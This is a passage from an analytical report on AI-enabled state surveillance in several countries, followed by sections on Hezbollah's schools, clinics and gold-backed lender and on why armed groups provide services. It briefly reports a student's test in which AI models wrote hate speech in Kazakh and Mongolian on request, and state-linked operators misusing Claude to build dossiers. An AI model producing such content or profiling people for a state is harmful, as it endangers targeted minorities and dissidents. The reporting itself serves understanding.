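The equipment may also be less effective outside China. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) accepts that it does improve surveillance for governments that import it, but argues that China's system is formidable because it combines technology with the Communist Party's organisation, which other governments cannot buy.

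### Six systems in six countries

Contract statistics reveal little about how operators use a system. To study this, Sania, Ziosi and Barez's June 2026 paper, *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six AI systems from the first idea to current use. Each system had to serve surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, and the set had to cover different kinds of political regime. The selection also required credible evidence that each system used machine learning or other advanced statistics, and enough public information in English.

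| System | Operator | What it does | Documented outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate readers, United States | Police, businesses, homeowners' associations | Records passing vehicles and makes them searchable | Searches for which officers gave only vague reasons |
| Live facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | 13 police forces | Looks for suspects among passers-by | Auditors found that officers had wide discretion |
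| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | City welfare department | Flags benefit applications for possible fraud | More wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants; the city dropped it |
| Lavender, Gaza | Israeli military | Recommends people as military targets | Reported use in lethal strikes, with a 10% error rate |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Regional police | Combines personal data and flags residents | Mass detention of Uyghurs |
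| Sfera, Moscow metro | Russian authorities | Recognises passengers' faces | Detention of 141 people over protests by 2022 |

Sania and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that the features that help authoritarian practices did not differ sharply between democracies and autocracies. In both kinds of country, police reused data that other departments had collected for ordinary administration, and staff skipped required checks. Israeli analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender recommended.

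The choice of cases limits what the paper can prove. The researchers looked for systems controversial enough to have left a public record, and they put off studying features that protect people. Their cases show that a democracy can run a system with dangerous features, but not how often this happens or whether the harm is comparable. Amsterdam's system wrongly flagged some welfare applicants in a trial, while Xinjiang's helped to put people in camps. Sania and colleagues warn against generalising from six cases.

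### China in 2025 and 2026

The Xinjiang system did not need advanced AI. It takes in biometric, medical, location and phone data, and officials can add that a resident has donated to a mosque. But according to the investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, it used simple fixed rules, not machine-learning predictions, to select people for detention. AI made it easier to collect information about people, and the detentions also depended on officials who were willing to detain them on flimsy grounds.

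Police officers in Chinese cities increasingly direct patrols from screens in command centres, and language models have begun to take over this coordinating work, according to *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), the Portuguese translation of a *Journal of Democracy* article. Yeung (2025), in *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, reports findings by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research body that receives money from the Australian and other governments. The institute found AI in use in policing, courts and prisons in some parts of China, including software that monitors prisoners' moods. Big cities such as Shanghai are far ahead of rural provinces in using AI.

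The American company Anthropic disclosed one of the clearest recent cases, which the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) summarises. Between December 2025 and August 2026, operators whom Anthropic suspected of links to the Chinese state used its Claude models to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations, Falun Gong practitioners and others, which is the work of a junior intelligence analyst. Anthropic could discover the operation and shut it down because the operators used its own service rather than an open-weight model. Nobody has shown publicly how the dossiers affected the people in them.

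Automated censorship still has gaps. A Chinese law on "ethnic unity" took effect in mid-2026, and enforcing it online means policing minority languages. Lopez, in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China’s Ethnic Unity Law*, tested AI models and found that they would write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. This was a small test by a student, but it is consistent with language models' tendency to work worse in languages with less training data.

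RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026) draws on journals that Chinese security forces publish for their own staff. It finds that the Ministry of Public Security has built population-wide profiling, while other agencies have narrower tools. It warns that earlier intervention produces more false alarms, and that local officials still have strong reasons to manipulate the data. This supports the earlier argument that AI does not free a ruler from bad information.

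### Russia

Moscow introduced the facial recognition system Sfera as a convenient way to pay metro fares. Police then used it against protesters, and many past protesters reported that officers arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest was under way. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data did not protect them because it exempts law enforcement and the intelligence services.

The detentions are better evidence than a contract because they show that police used the system against particular people. They do not show how many protests Sfera prevented. In March 2022 Russia also introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its army, and that threat can keep people at home even without cameras.

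Russia's newer controls are cruder. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) describes a 19-day shutdown of mobile internet in Moscow in March 2026, and a law that lets the security service cut off the internet when the president issues a decree. The essay is the main text of *Freedom on the Net 2026*, the annual report on internet freedom from the American organisation Freedom House. Switching off a network requires control of the companies that run it, but it doesn't require AI.

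### The United States

Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates and now operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Its customers, many of them private, own the data. A homeowners' association can put a camera at the entrance to an estate and let the local police search the records. The police can also connect the cameras to national databases, some of which are routinely out of date, so an officer may stop the driver of a car that is no longer wanted.

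In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had searched the network on behalf of federal immigration agents. Sania and colleagues add that informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws that restrict the use of such data. Officers must record a reason for every search, but these are often too vague to audit. Since 2025, immigration agents have also used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to compare people's faces with photographs in government databases.

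In 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a report by its advisers confirming that federal intelligence agencies also buy commercial data, including location records from phones. These purchases can give an agency information it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. AI makes it practical to search this much data.

Published evidence shows that agents can trace a car or identify a face faster than before, but no study comparable to *AI-tocracy* has measured whether this leads to more deportations or discourages protest. Vesteinsson reports that federal officers extensively surveilled online activists organising against immigration agents in Minnesota, and that the government prosecuted online journalists who covered the protests, but does not attribute either to AI. Some of the repression needed very little technology, as when police in Tennessee jailed a man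 for 37 days over a Facebook meme about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

### Why falling freedom scores do not settle the matter

Freedom House's full *Freedom on the Net 2026* report, which covers June 2025 to May 2026, records a 16th consecutive annual decline in global internet freedom. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries it assessed and improved in eight. Freedom House dropped 34 other countries from this edition, so the totals are not directly comparable with those of earlier years. The United States scored 73 out of 100, the same as the year before.

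Broader measures of democracy have also fallen. The V-Dem Institute, which asks experts to rate countries' elections, courts and media, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. This was the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies.

These declines can't simply be attributed to the spread of AI. The timing doesn't fit very well, since internet freedom was already falling in 2011 and Chinese police rolled out facial recognition only from the mid-2010s. Freedom House also bases each country's score on 21 questions, and this year's largest fall was in Iran, mainly because the government killed and imprisoned protesters and cut off the internet. Those actions would lower a country's score whether or not its police used AI.

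Rising AI use and falling scores may also have a common cause. A frightened government may close newspapers, arrest critics and buy surveillance software in the same year. Its score would then fall as its use of AI rose, even if the software had no effect. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare similar places that have different amounts of AI for reasons unrelated to their politics. The weather comparison in *AI-tocracy* partly does this within one country, but nobody has done the equivalent for the worldwide decline.

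### Where surveillance failed or was withdrawn

United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that Iranian authorities were using drones and facial recognition to enforce the compulsory headscarf. In January 2026, protests over the economy still spread from Tehran across the country, partly through social media. The government ended the uprising by older means. According to Vesteinsson, it killed thousands of people, imprisoned around 50,000 and shut down nearly all internet access for 20 days.

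Heavy surveillance has sometimes failed to prevent mass protest. In November 2022 people in Shanghai, Beijing and other heavily watched Chinese cities demonstrated against covid restrictions, some holding up blank sheets of paper. The police traced many participants afterwards, but the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government ran extensive censorship and surveillance for a decade but still fell to a mass uprising in August 2024.

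These cases show that surveillance can fail, but not how often. If police prevent a protest by visiting its organisers the night before, there is usually no public record of it, so any list of known protests will overstate how often surveillance fails. Iran also shows that a government can survive when its surveillance fails if its soldiers are willing to shoot protesters.

Courts and elected authorities have sometimes ended the use of an AI system. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a program that combined personal records to find likely welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Amsterdam meant SlimmeCheck to be a fairer system, but gave it up when tests showed that it was biased and performed worse than the existing procedure. Sania and colleagues think it helped that officials could point to published test results when they backed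 down. In the United States, Austin ended its licence-plate reader programme in 2025 after residents objected.

Voters can also remove the people who run the surveillance. Gambians voted out Yahya Jammeh in 2016, and Vesteinsson reports that internet freedom in the Gambia has improved steadily since. Bangladesh made this year's largest gain in internet freedom, with its first year free of internet shutdowns since 2016. But its interim government used some of Hasina's methods against her supporters, and more than 280 journalists still faced politicised charges in May 2026.

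### Effects, purchases and announcements

Very few claims about AI and state control are based on measured changes in people's behaviour. The weather comparison in *AI-tocracy* is the strongest evidence of such a change, followed by the later correlations across Chinese cities. The detentions in Moscow and Xinjiang are also documented outcomes, but nobody knows how many people the police would have detained without the AI systems.

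Much of the news from 2025 and 2026 is about purchases. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a *Financial Times* review of Chinese police tenders. Local authorities are ordering cameras and servers that detect a gathering crowd, or that find footage when an officer types a description such as "a woman in a red hat". A manager at Hikvision told the newspaper that police no longer need to go through footage by hand, but Hikvision makes and sells such cameras. The tenders record what the police ordered and contain nothing about arrests or protests.

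The sums are small, but they are a poor guide to how much the purchases matter. The Insider's *FT*, a Russian summary of the same review, puts the 12 tenders at roughly 1 to 10 million yuan per district, compared with about 300 billion yuan for the first generation of the whole network. If each of China's roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts spent 10 million yuan, the total would be around 28 billion, less than a tenth of the original cost, because the cameras are already installed. In the United States, the immigration agency gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million in 2025 for ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for deportation and track departures. The contract is evidence of what the agency wants, but its effect on deportations has not yet been measured.

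Other systems are still being planned or researched. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet-censorship equipment to governments, has been working on software to predict who will become a dissident. Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk* reports that the work seems to be at the research stage and that American limits on chip exports have apparently slowed it. In September 2026 Hong Kong's chief executive announced an "AI City Brain" that would analyse data from across the government in real time. A senior official said it was not meant for watching individuals, but the plan includes law-enforcement tools. Nobody outside the government can check the official's claim until the system is running.

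## How did Hezbollah come to run schools, clinics and a lender?

Hezbollah began as a militia in the Lebanese civil war of 1975–90 and built most of its schools and clinics after the fighting ended. It faced little competition from public healthcare. In 2006 the government ran only about 5 of Lebanon's 160 hospitals and a tenth of its 453 registered clinics, according to *Bricks and Mortar Clientelism*, Cammett and Issar's 2010 study of how Lebanese parties distribute welfare. Religious charities and parties tied to a particular religious community ran about half of the schools, hospitals and clinics outside the public sector.

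### The militia came first

Lebanon divides political power among its religious communities. Christians and Muslims each hold half of the 128 seats in parliament, and the prime minister is always a Sunni Muslim. The size of each community is so sensitive a subject that the country has not held a census since 1932. Estimates put the Shia at 25 to 35 percent of the population. They long had less wealth and political influence than the Sunnis.

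During Lebanon's civil war, the government lost control of much of the country. Militias provided services in the areas they held, partly to persuade residents not to flee, so Hezbollah was not the first armed group to run clinics. It emerged in 1982, after Israel invaded Lebanon, with support from the new revolutionary government in Iran. Its founding letter of 1985 pledged obedience to Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini.

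Hezbollah describes itself as a response to the Israeli occupation. A very critical history from the Hoover Institution calls it a product of the civil war, and argues that Iranian-backed networks were already forming and driving rivals out of Shia politics before Israel's invasion. Its best evidence is that Hezbollah kept its weapons after Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000. Hezbollah replied that Israel still held disputed land on the border. The two explanations are compatible, since the movement took up the occupation as its cause and had room to organise because the state had collapsed.

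Hezbollah first provided services to its fighters, their families and its core supporters around Baalbek, in eastern Lebanon. It opened medical facilities there and in the southern town of Nabatieh in the mid-1980s. It soon expanded into Beirut's southern suburbs, where many Shia had settled after leaving the south. It was still competing for Shia support with the Amal Movement, an older Shia party and militia, and with the Communist Party.

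The Taif accord of 1989, which set the terms for ending the war, required every militia to dissolve and give its weapons to the state. Libnanews' *Accord de Taëf* (2026) notes that the text makes no exception for Hezbollah. But Hezbollah called itself a resistance movement and was the only armed group that refused to disarm, according to Naharnet's *US envoy says Hezbollah should disarm 'voluntarily'* (2026).

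The political party and most of the welfare network then grew together in peacetime. Hezbollah won seats in every national election after the war but refused cabinet posts until 2005. The Hoover essay argues that this let other parties take the blame for a corrupt government while Hezbollah built its own institutions. In May 2008 Hezbollah used its weapons against domestic rivals, and the settlement that followed gave it and Amal a veto over government decisions.

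### Schools and healthcare

Cammett and Issar counted 24 clinics, four hospitals and 26 schools that Hezbollah ran directly or through associated agencies. A closely linked network ran seven more schools. Hezbollah also had a construction company, an agricultural institute and Emdad, an agency for extremely poor families. These figures are from 2010 or earlier, and Hezbollah has fought several wars since.

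The 26 schools were about 1% of all schools in Lebanon, and the clinics about 5% of registered clinics. The government had nearly twice as many clinics, and half of all schools were public. So Flanigan and Abdel-Samad's judgement that the network far exceeded the state's capacity can't be right for the country as a whole, at least if capacity means buildings. It is more plausible for the southern suburbs, where about half a million Shia lived and Hezbollah and its affiliates had at least four major clinics, a hospital and six schools.

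In *Informal politics and inequity of access to health care in Lebanon*, Chen and Cammett (2012) report that the Lebanese government paid for almost 47% of all health spending in 2006, and patients paid about 39% themselves. The main public programme is supposed to cover 85% of any citizen's hospital fees. But the government was behind with its payments, so some hospitals turned away patients who had neither money nor a voucher from a powerful politician. The director of a major hospital admitted that party leaders phoned him to arrange beds for their supporters.

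A party can therefore take credit for treatment that taxpayers funded, and it has influence well beyond the hospitals it owns. The description "a state within a state" does not fully fit Hezbollah, because it and its rivals gain supporters partly by controlling access to government benefits.

The state also helps fund education, but private schools charge fees, and many families borrow to pay them. A 55-year-old woman told Amnesty International that she had taken one loan after another from Hezbollah's lender for her children's schooling, repaying about $50 a month.

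Even Hezbollah's critics told Cammett's researchers that its institutions in the southern suburbs treated Christian, Sunni and Druze patients at competitive prices. But some of its programmes explicitly give priority to fighters and the families of "martyrs", and staff said openly that they aimed their services at the Shia.

The services also have a reputation for quality. In Good Authority's *How Hezbollah helps (and what it gets out of it)* (2014), the political scientist Melani Cammett cites school test results and, for other services, anecdotal evidence. She attributes the quality mainly to discipline and a clear hierarchy, which make it easier to train staff and standardise procedures. Piety is a less likely explanation, because other religious charities have equally devout staff but no such reputation.

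### How Al-Qard al-Hassan lends

Al-Qard al-Hassan, whose name means "the benevolent loan", makes small loans without interest, as Islamic law requires. Iran helped to create it in 1982. But experts cited in Boursorama's *Al-Qard al-Hassan, société financière du Hezbollah visée par Israël et les Etats-Unis* (2026), an AFP report, say it now finances itself, mainly through the Lebanese Shia community.

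Most published accounts describe loans against gold. A customer takes jewellery to a branch, where staff weigh and value it, and she leaves with cash and a receipt. The association moves the gold to a secret vault and returns it several days after she repays the whole loan. A customer without gold can use another depositor as guarantor, according to *Hezbollah Creates New Entities to Evade Pressure on Al-Qard Al-Hasan*, published on the website of Kataeb, a rival Christian party.

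In *The Fate of Gold in Hezbollah's Vaults*, an article for the American-funded outlet Alhurra, Chbaro describes one such loan to a woman called Umm Hassan. She pawned a necklace weighing about 15 grams for $700 and said she was repaying $35 a month over two years. At that rate she would repay the $700 in 20 months, but two years of payments would total $840, so either "two years" was approximate or she was also paying about $140 in charges.

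The lender hardly needs to investigate a borrower's income because it holds gold as security. At the early 2026 price of about $5,000 an ounce, 15 grams of 18-carat gold contained about $1,800 worth of metal. Umm Hassan therefore had a strong reason to pay the last instalments on a $700 loan, but she also stood to lose far more than the lender if the necklace disappeared.

The law gives her little protection. Amnesty International's *Lebanon*, a March 2026 statement, says that the association has operated under a government licence for non-governmental organisations since 1987 but has no licence from the central bank. It still takes deposits of cash and gold, and has run cash machines. A researcher in financial crime told Chbaro that ordinary civil law covers its disputes with customers, and that it is not subject to the capital requirements and guarantees that apply to banks. No independent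 body checks how much gold is in its vaults.

Estimates of the association's size come from the association itself and from outlets hostile to it. AFP reports the association's claim that it made 212,000 loans worth $553 million in 2020 and 2021, an average of about $2,600 each. Alhurra's *How Does Hezbollah Re-Engineers Its Financial Arm?* gives unofficial figures of up to 200,000 borrowers, 100,000 depositors and $500 million in small loans a year. Both sets of figures can be right only if annual lending almost doubled after 2021. Kataeb reports more than 300,000 clients in 2024, which matches Alhurra's combined total of borrowers and depositors, but both figures may come from the same source.

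When Lebanon's banks collapsed in 2019, they stopped lending and limited withdrawals, but Hezbollah's lender, Al-Qard al-Hassan, kept lending. It had been under American sanctions since 2007, and its distance from the banking system probably helped it. It protected itself from the fall of the Lebanese pound by making borrowers repay at the black-market exchange rate, according to the Lebanese site Daraj. It also lent money for solar panels because the public electricity supply kept failing, Space War reports.

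The association says it serves all Lebanese. Amnesty International interviewed 12 customers, including a Christian woman who first borrowed in 2023 against three broken gold chains and a Sunni man who had only recently learned he was eligible. But Amnesty chose people from diverse backgrounds, so its interviews can't show how common such customers are. The scholar Joseph Daher told Daraj that non-Shia depositors are exceptions.

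### Who gets help, and what the parties get back

Cammett has done much of the best research on what Lebanese parties gain from providing welfare. She and Issar mapped 480 clinics, 164 hospitals and 1,393 private schools and drew on more than 300 interviews. They compared Hezbollah with the Future Movement, then the main Sunni party, led by the Hariri family. Both had wealthy foreign backers, Iran for Hezbollah and Saudi Arabia for the Future Movement.

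The median Hezbollah institution was in an area where more than 98% of registered voters were Shia, while the median Future Movement institution was in an area where 58% were Sunni. Part of the gap arises because the Shia live in more uniform areas, so Cammett and Issar also used a statistical model that allowed for this. They measured how mixed an area was on a scale from 0, where everyone belongs to one community, towards 1. For each extra 0.1, the odds that an institution there belonged to Hezbollah rather than the Future Movement fell by a third.

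If anything, the map makes Hezbollah's institutions look more mixed than they were, because its population data came from voter registers and Lebanese people often vote in their family's home village rather than where they live. In the district of Baabda, which includes part of the southern suburbs, only 23% of voters were Shia. But a household survey found that 93% of residents of Haret Hreik, a neighbourhood in the district, were Shia.

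Cammett and Issar attribute the difference to what each party wanted from people. Under the electoral system of the time, everyone in a district voted for candidates from several communities, so a party that wanted to win seats had to court voters from outside its own community. In March 2000, five months before an election, the Hariri family's foundation opened a clinic in Karm al-Zeitoun, an overwhelmingly Christian part of Beirut. Hezbollah also needed fighters, and demonstrators who would turn out at short notice, so it made sense to spend heavily on a smaller, committed group.

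Sharing a party's sect did not guarantee help from it. Hezbollah did little for the Shia villages of Jbeil, north of Beirut, where it was not seriously contesting elections. The Future Movement neglected poor Sunnis in the Beirut suburb of Ouzai, even though they had campaigned for it and asked it for a clinic.

In Good Authority, Cammett writes that Hezbollah began to help a wider range of people in the mid-2000s, when it was seeking government posts and wanted to look fit to govern. After it sent fighters to support Bashar al-Assad in the Syrian civil war, reports suggested that it was again favouring its core supporters, especially fighters' families.

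Chen and Cammett used a 2008 national survey of 1,789 people to test whether political activity, such as volunteering for a party or displaying its posters, was linked to receiving financial help with healthcare. For a woman in her forties, the estimated chance of having received help rose from 31% with no political activity to 58% with the highest activity score. People who volunteered were more likely to have received help, but voting made no clear difference.

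The survey can't show whether parties reward activists or people become active out of gratitude for help such as an operation. It does suggest that merely sympathising with Hezbollah brought little material benefit. Only 34% of Hezbollah's 121 supporters in the sample had received help, compared with 31% of people who supported no party, 53% of Future Movement supporters and 75% of the 48 Amal supporters. These percentages do not adjust for income or age, and the help could have come from anyone.

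There is less evidence on what Hezbollah gains from providing these services. In a 2001 poll, more than half of voters named a candidate's social services as one of their two main reasons for choosing that candidate. Hezbollah's share of the Christian vote rose between 2005 and 2009. It had helped Christian families affected by its 2006 war with Israel, but it had also formed an alliance with a large Christian party, which Cammett thinks probably explains most of the rise. She says her research on the effects of welfare is less systematic than her research on who provides it. Her interviews suggest that a good clinic can also impress people who have never used it, because it makes the party look competent.

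### War and money trouble, 2024 to 2026

On 20 October 2024, during a war with Hezbollah, Israel began bombing Al-Qard al-Hassan, an association that Amnesty International's *Israel/Lebanon* (2024) called Lebanon's biggest provider of small loans. Israel says the association finances Hezbollah's military activities. Amnesty says the strikes probably amounted to attacks on civilian property, and that financial links alone do not make a building a lawful target.

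The association recovered quickly. It announced in December 2024 that 16 branches had reopened, and its main Beirut branch reopened the following May, according to This Is Beirut's *Al-Qard al-Hassan*. In July 2025 the central bank told licensed financial institutions to stop dealing with the association. Two months later, the association's employees set up Jood, a gold-trading company. One branch was registered to two mid-level employees who were not under sanctions, according to Long War Journal's *US Treasury sanctions Hezbollah front designed to insulate terror group's gold reserves* (2026). The American government imposed sanctions on Jood in February 2026 and accused it of turning Hezbollah's gold into usable money.

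That month Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, promised three months' shelter to everyone who had lost a home in the fighting. He said this was the state's responsibility but the state could not meet it, according to Ya Libnan's *US imposes sanctions on Joud a Hezbollah gold firm* (2026).

On 2 March 2026 Hezbollah attacked Israel in response to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By 10 March the Israeli military said it had struck around 30 of the association's branches, which would be nearly all of them. The remaining branches closed. Umm Hassan had one instalment left to pay and could not reach anyone to ask where her necklace was.

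By August Hezbollah was in one of its worst financial crises for years. *كيف تسبب سقوط الأسد في تجفيف تمويل «حزب الله»؟* (2026), the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's summary of a *New York Times* report, says that Hezbollah was cutting welfare to protect its fighters' pay. It links the shortage to the fall of Assad, Hezbollah's ally in Syria, and to American and Israeli pressure. In November Houssari's *Can Hezbollah's shadow financial network survive fresh US sanctions?* (2026) put fighters' pay at a reported $500 to $700 a month in cash, well above Lebanon's minimum wage of $312.

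The Lebanese government has also become bolder. In August 2025 it adopted a policy that only the state may hold weapons, and in March 2026 it ordered Hezbollah to end its military activities. An agreement in June tied Israel's phased withdrawal to Hezbollah's disarmament (Cornwell and Gebeily, 2026, *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament, sources say*). By mid-November nobody had certified any of the first "pilot zones" as disarmed (Eurasia Review, *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*). Hezbollah will not discuss disarming until Israel leaves, and Israel wants proof of disarmament before withdrawing.

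The justice minister referred Al-Qard al-Hassan to the public prosecutor in June 2026, according to Al Bilad's *لبنان.. إحالة "القرض الحسن" التابعة لحزب الله إلى النيابة* (2026). Libnanews' *Al Qard Al Hassan devant la justice* (2026) reports that by October a court case was under way and the interior ministry was waiting for the outcome. It is unclear how many branches are now lending.

Hezbollah itself still functions as a party and an armed force. In October security forces stopped a vehicle carrying about 780 kilograms of explosives, which Hezbollah admitted were its own. On 1 December the cabinet sent the case to the country's top security court. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out before the decision, but those of its ally Amal stayed. *Hezbollah blocks Beirut roads after cabinet refers explosives case* (Prentis, 2026) reports that Hezbollah's supporters blocked roads in the city,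 including one to the airport. Arab News' *Hezbollah's mobilization fails to stop government sending explosives case to Judicial Council* cites an estimate by the army and security agencies that no more than 200 people joined the main sit-in.

The network is therefore good at surviving but unreliable for the people who depend on it. Mohammad Fheili, a banking specialist in Beirut, argues in International Policy Digest that under financial pressure Hezbollah mostly learns to hide its money better, because Lebanon now runs largely on cash. The creation of Jood supports his view. Pressure can still do damage, as the welfare cuts show, but much of the damage falls on patients and poor families because Hezbollah pays its fighters first. Lebanon's licensed banks have also failed their customers, which helps explain why people still entrust their jewellery to an unregulated lender.

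### How far the comparison with AI goes

Al-Qard al-Hassan gained many customers, including some with no sympathy for Hezbollah, because the banks had shut their doors. An AI tutor or lending app could similarly attract people where the official service has stopped working. Either could also outgrow the rules that govern it, as Al-Qard al-Hassan did while licensed as a charity. A Lebanese commentator told Alhurra that the state could not regulate an institution of that size "overnight".

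The order of events is much harder to reproduce. Hezbollah had weapons, a foreign patron, a community and trusted local staff before it provided services on a large scale. Within its community, one depositor would guarantee another's loan, and people would hand their family's gold to a clerk.

AI would not have supplied any of these. It could value a necklace or answer a borrower's questions, but the lender still needs a vault, and borrowers must believe they will get their gold back. Cammett also argues that permanent buildings win loyalty partly because their expense shows that the provider means to stay. An AI service costs little to start in a new town or to withdraw, so people there have less reason to count on it.

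An AI service would have fewer branches for an air force to bomb. It would still need electricity, computers and usually a phone network, which someone else may control. Lending would also need cash, and medicine would need drugs and people who can treat wounds.

Suleyman and Bhaskar's example is therefore a better fit for an armed movement that adopts AI than for an AI service that grows into an armed movement. Hezbollah already keeps records on families and manages payments to them, and AI makes this work cheaper. In 2026 Hezbollah had to choose between welfare and its fighters' pay. If AI had cut the cost of its clinics and schools, it might have afforded more of both.

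## When do services win obedience for armed groups?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimates that 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest. The figure comes from a yearly survey of ICRC field offices (Bamber-Zryd, *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025*, 2025). About 74 million of these people live under an armed group's full control, and 130 million live in contested areas. The total is slightly lower than the 210 million that ICRC (2024) reported a year earlier, but 30 million higher than in 2021 (ICRC, *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups*, 2025).

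The ICRC defines an armed group as any non-state group that can cause violence of humanitarian concern. The definition doesn't depend on a group's aims, so it can cover rebels, militias and criminal gangs. The ICRC found 383 such groups in 2025. But *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) identified about 350 street gangs in the Colombian city of Medellín alone, so the ICRC's list must leave out most small gangs.

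Very few armed groups resemble Hezbollah in the services they provide. Bamber-Zryd reports that 68% of armed groups provide or impose security, 50% collect taxes and a third settle disputes. Only 15% provide healthcare and 13% schooling, and those that do have usually held their territory for a long time. Claire and Bamber-Zryd (2025) ask in *Navigating violence* how families find food, water and medical care where neither the state nor the armed groups will provide basic services.

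### Why some groups govern and others only take

Whether services win obedience depends partly on how long a group expects to stay. Suppose a village produces goods worth 100 a year. A gang that loots everything gets 100 only once, because the villagers then flee or stop planting. A gang that takes 20 a year will have earned more by the sixth year, but only if it still holds the village and there is still something to tax. The economist Mancur Olson called a gang that settles down and taxes people a "stationary bandit". Blattman and colleagues cite research from eastern Congo, which found that roving warlords settled and provided security and justice where local mines made large profits that were easy to tax.

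In *Rebelocracy* (2016), a book on Colombian communities during the civil war, the political scientist Ana Arjona found that armed groups made rules and kept order when they expected to stay. Groups that were fighting a rival for the area, or could not control their own men, usually did not. She also found that residents who already had trusted ways of settling disputes could resist together, and the armed group then tended to limit itself to collecting taxes and providing basic security.

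People's expectations also matter. Zachariah Mampilly's *Rebel Rulers*, which compares rebels in Sri Lanka, Sudan and Congo, argues that people who were used to state services expected the rebels to keep them going. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, let the government keep paying teachers and doctors in Tiger territory and supervised their work. Political scientist Megan Stewart found that rebels who want their own state are more likely than others to offer schooling and healthcare to people beyond their own supporters. Such rebels need to look like a government to both residents and foreign powers.

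Armed groups that hold territory for a long time do not always treat residents well. Many gangs in El Salvador held the same streets for years, but they extorted money from residents and provided little or no order in return. Blattman and colleagues suggest this was because El Salvador has almost no retail drug trade, so the gangs had no other local business that disorder would have put at risk.

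### The club model

Residents can obey a gang without liking it, but a group that plans attacks needs more than obedience from its members, because a single informer can get all the others arrested. Berman and Laitin (2008) argue in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* that services help solve this problem.

They started from a theory about peaceful sects by the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who wanted to know why people join strict religious groups that ban ordinary pleasures and demand large sacrifices. He argued that such groups are good at mutual aid. Where the government and the market both work badly, members teach one another's children, nurse the sick and support widows. This depends on everyone giving time, so a member who would rather earn money elsewhere weakens it. Bans on consumption make outside earnings less useful, and a sacrifice such as years of religious study discourages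 people with good prospects elsewhere from joining. *Religious extremism*, by Iannaccone and Berman, accordingly treats sects as producers of club goods, which a group can withdraw from anyone who leaves.

Berman had already applied the theory to ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel. When the community received larger subsidies, its demands on members grew. Within two decades, men were spending over ten years longer in full-time religious study, and women were having over one more child each.

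Berman and Laitin's contribution was to add violence and the possibility of betrayal. A simplified version of their argument is that a member stays loyal if

S ≥ O + R

where S is the value of the group's services to the member, O is the value of what the member could get outside the group, and R is the reward for betraying it. Suppose S is 5,000 dollars a year, O is 2,000 and R is 2,500. Betrayal would bring 4,500, so the member stays. If the government then opens a clinic and a school nearby and O rises to 3,000, betrayal would bring 5,500 and the member leaves.

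Services give a member a reason to stay only if leaving means losing them. If the group opened a clinic to everyone in town, and it was worth 1,000 dollars a year to each person, a former member could still use it. O would again rise to 3,000 and the member would leave, as they would if the government had built the clinic. A movement that needs to keep secrets therefore has a reason to favour its own people when it provides services, as Hezbollah does in some of its programmes.

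The reward for betrayal also depends on what the member knows. With O at 2,000, the group in the example can withstand any reward up to 3,000. The police might pay less than that for a tip about a roadside ambush and far more for one about a plot to bomb a ministry. Groups with generous services should therefore have their greatest advantage in attacks on valuable, well-defended targets.

The condition leaves out belief in the cause and fear of punishment. Either could keep a member loyal even when, by this calculation, the member would gain from betrayal.

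### Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic Jihad

Berman and Laitin tested the model on data about terrorist attacks in Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon. They found that religious groups that provided services were more lethal than other groups, whatever type of attack they used. These groups also carried out suicide attacks more often and more effectively than secular groups.

Berman and Laitin's most informative comparison is between three religious groups with very similar beliefs about holy war. Hamas and Hezbollah ran large welfare networks, and Palestinian Islamic Jihad did not. Hamas and Hezbollah were more lethal in suicide attacks than Islamic Jihad, even though Islamic Jihad had more experience than Hamas. Berman and Laitin conclude that other researchers have overrated theology as a motive. They also cite the psychologist Ariel Merari, who interviewed Palestinians whose suicide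 attacks had failed. None named religion or rewards in the afterlife as their main motive.

The comparison covers many attacks but only three organisations, which differ in more than the welfare they provide. Hamas, for example, had far more popular support than Islamic Jihad. Lethality is also an indirect measure of loyalty, since a group with better bomb-makers will kill more people even if its members are just as likely to inform on it.

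A 2022 review of Berman's later book, *Radical, Religious, and Violent*, in the National Catholic Reporter joked that he had left the religion out of religious terrorism, and added that Berman would partly agree. The objection has some merit, because comparing three groups with similar beliefs can show that services matter among believers but can't show that belief doesn't matter. A shared faith may make people willing to accept the sacrifices in the first place. But an armed group can evidently get extreme loyalty without being a religious club, since the Tamil Tigers were nominally atheist and, according to Berman and Laitin, carried out more suicide attacks in the 1980s than anyone else.

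If the model is right, better public services should weaken armed groups. Medellín is one of the few places where researchers have measured how they respond when the state comes closer.

### Gangs that govern more near the police

Medellín is a prosperous city of 2.6 million people with a competent administration. Nearly every poor or middle-income neighbourhood also has a *combo*, a gang with perhaps 15 to 40 paid members that earns most of its money by selling drugs. Many combos stop street fights, punish thieves and collect debts. They typically charge households about $1 a week and businesses about $2 for this protection.

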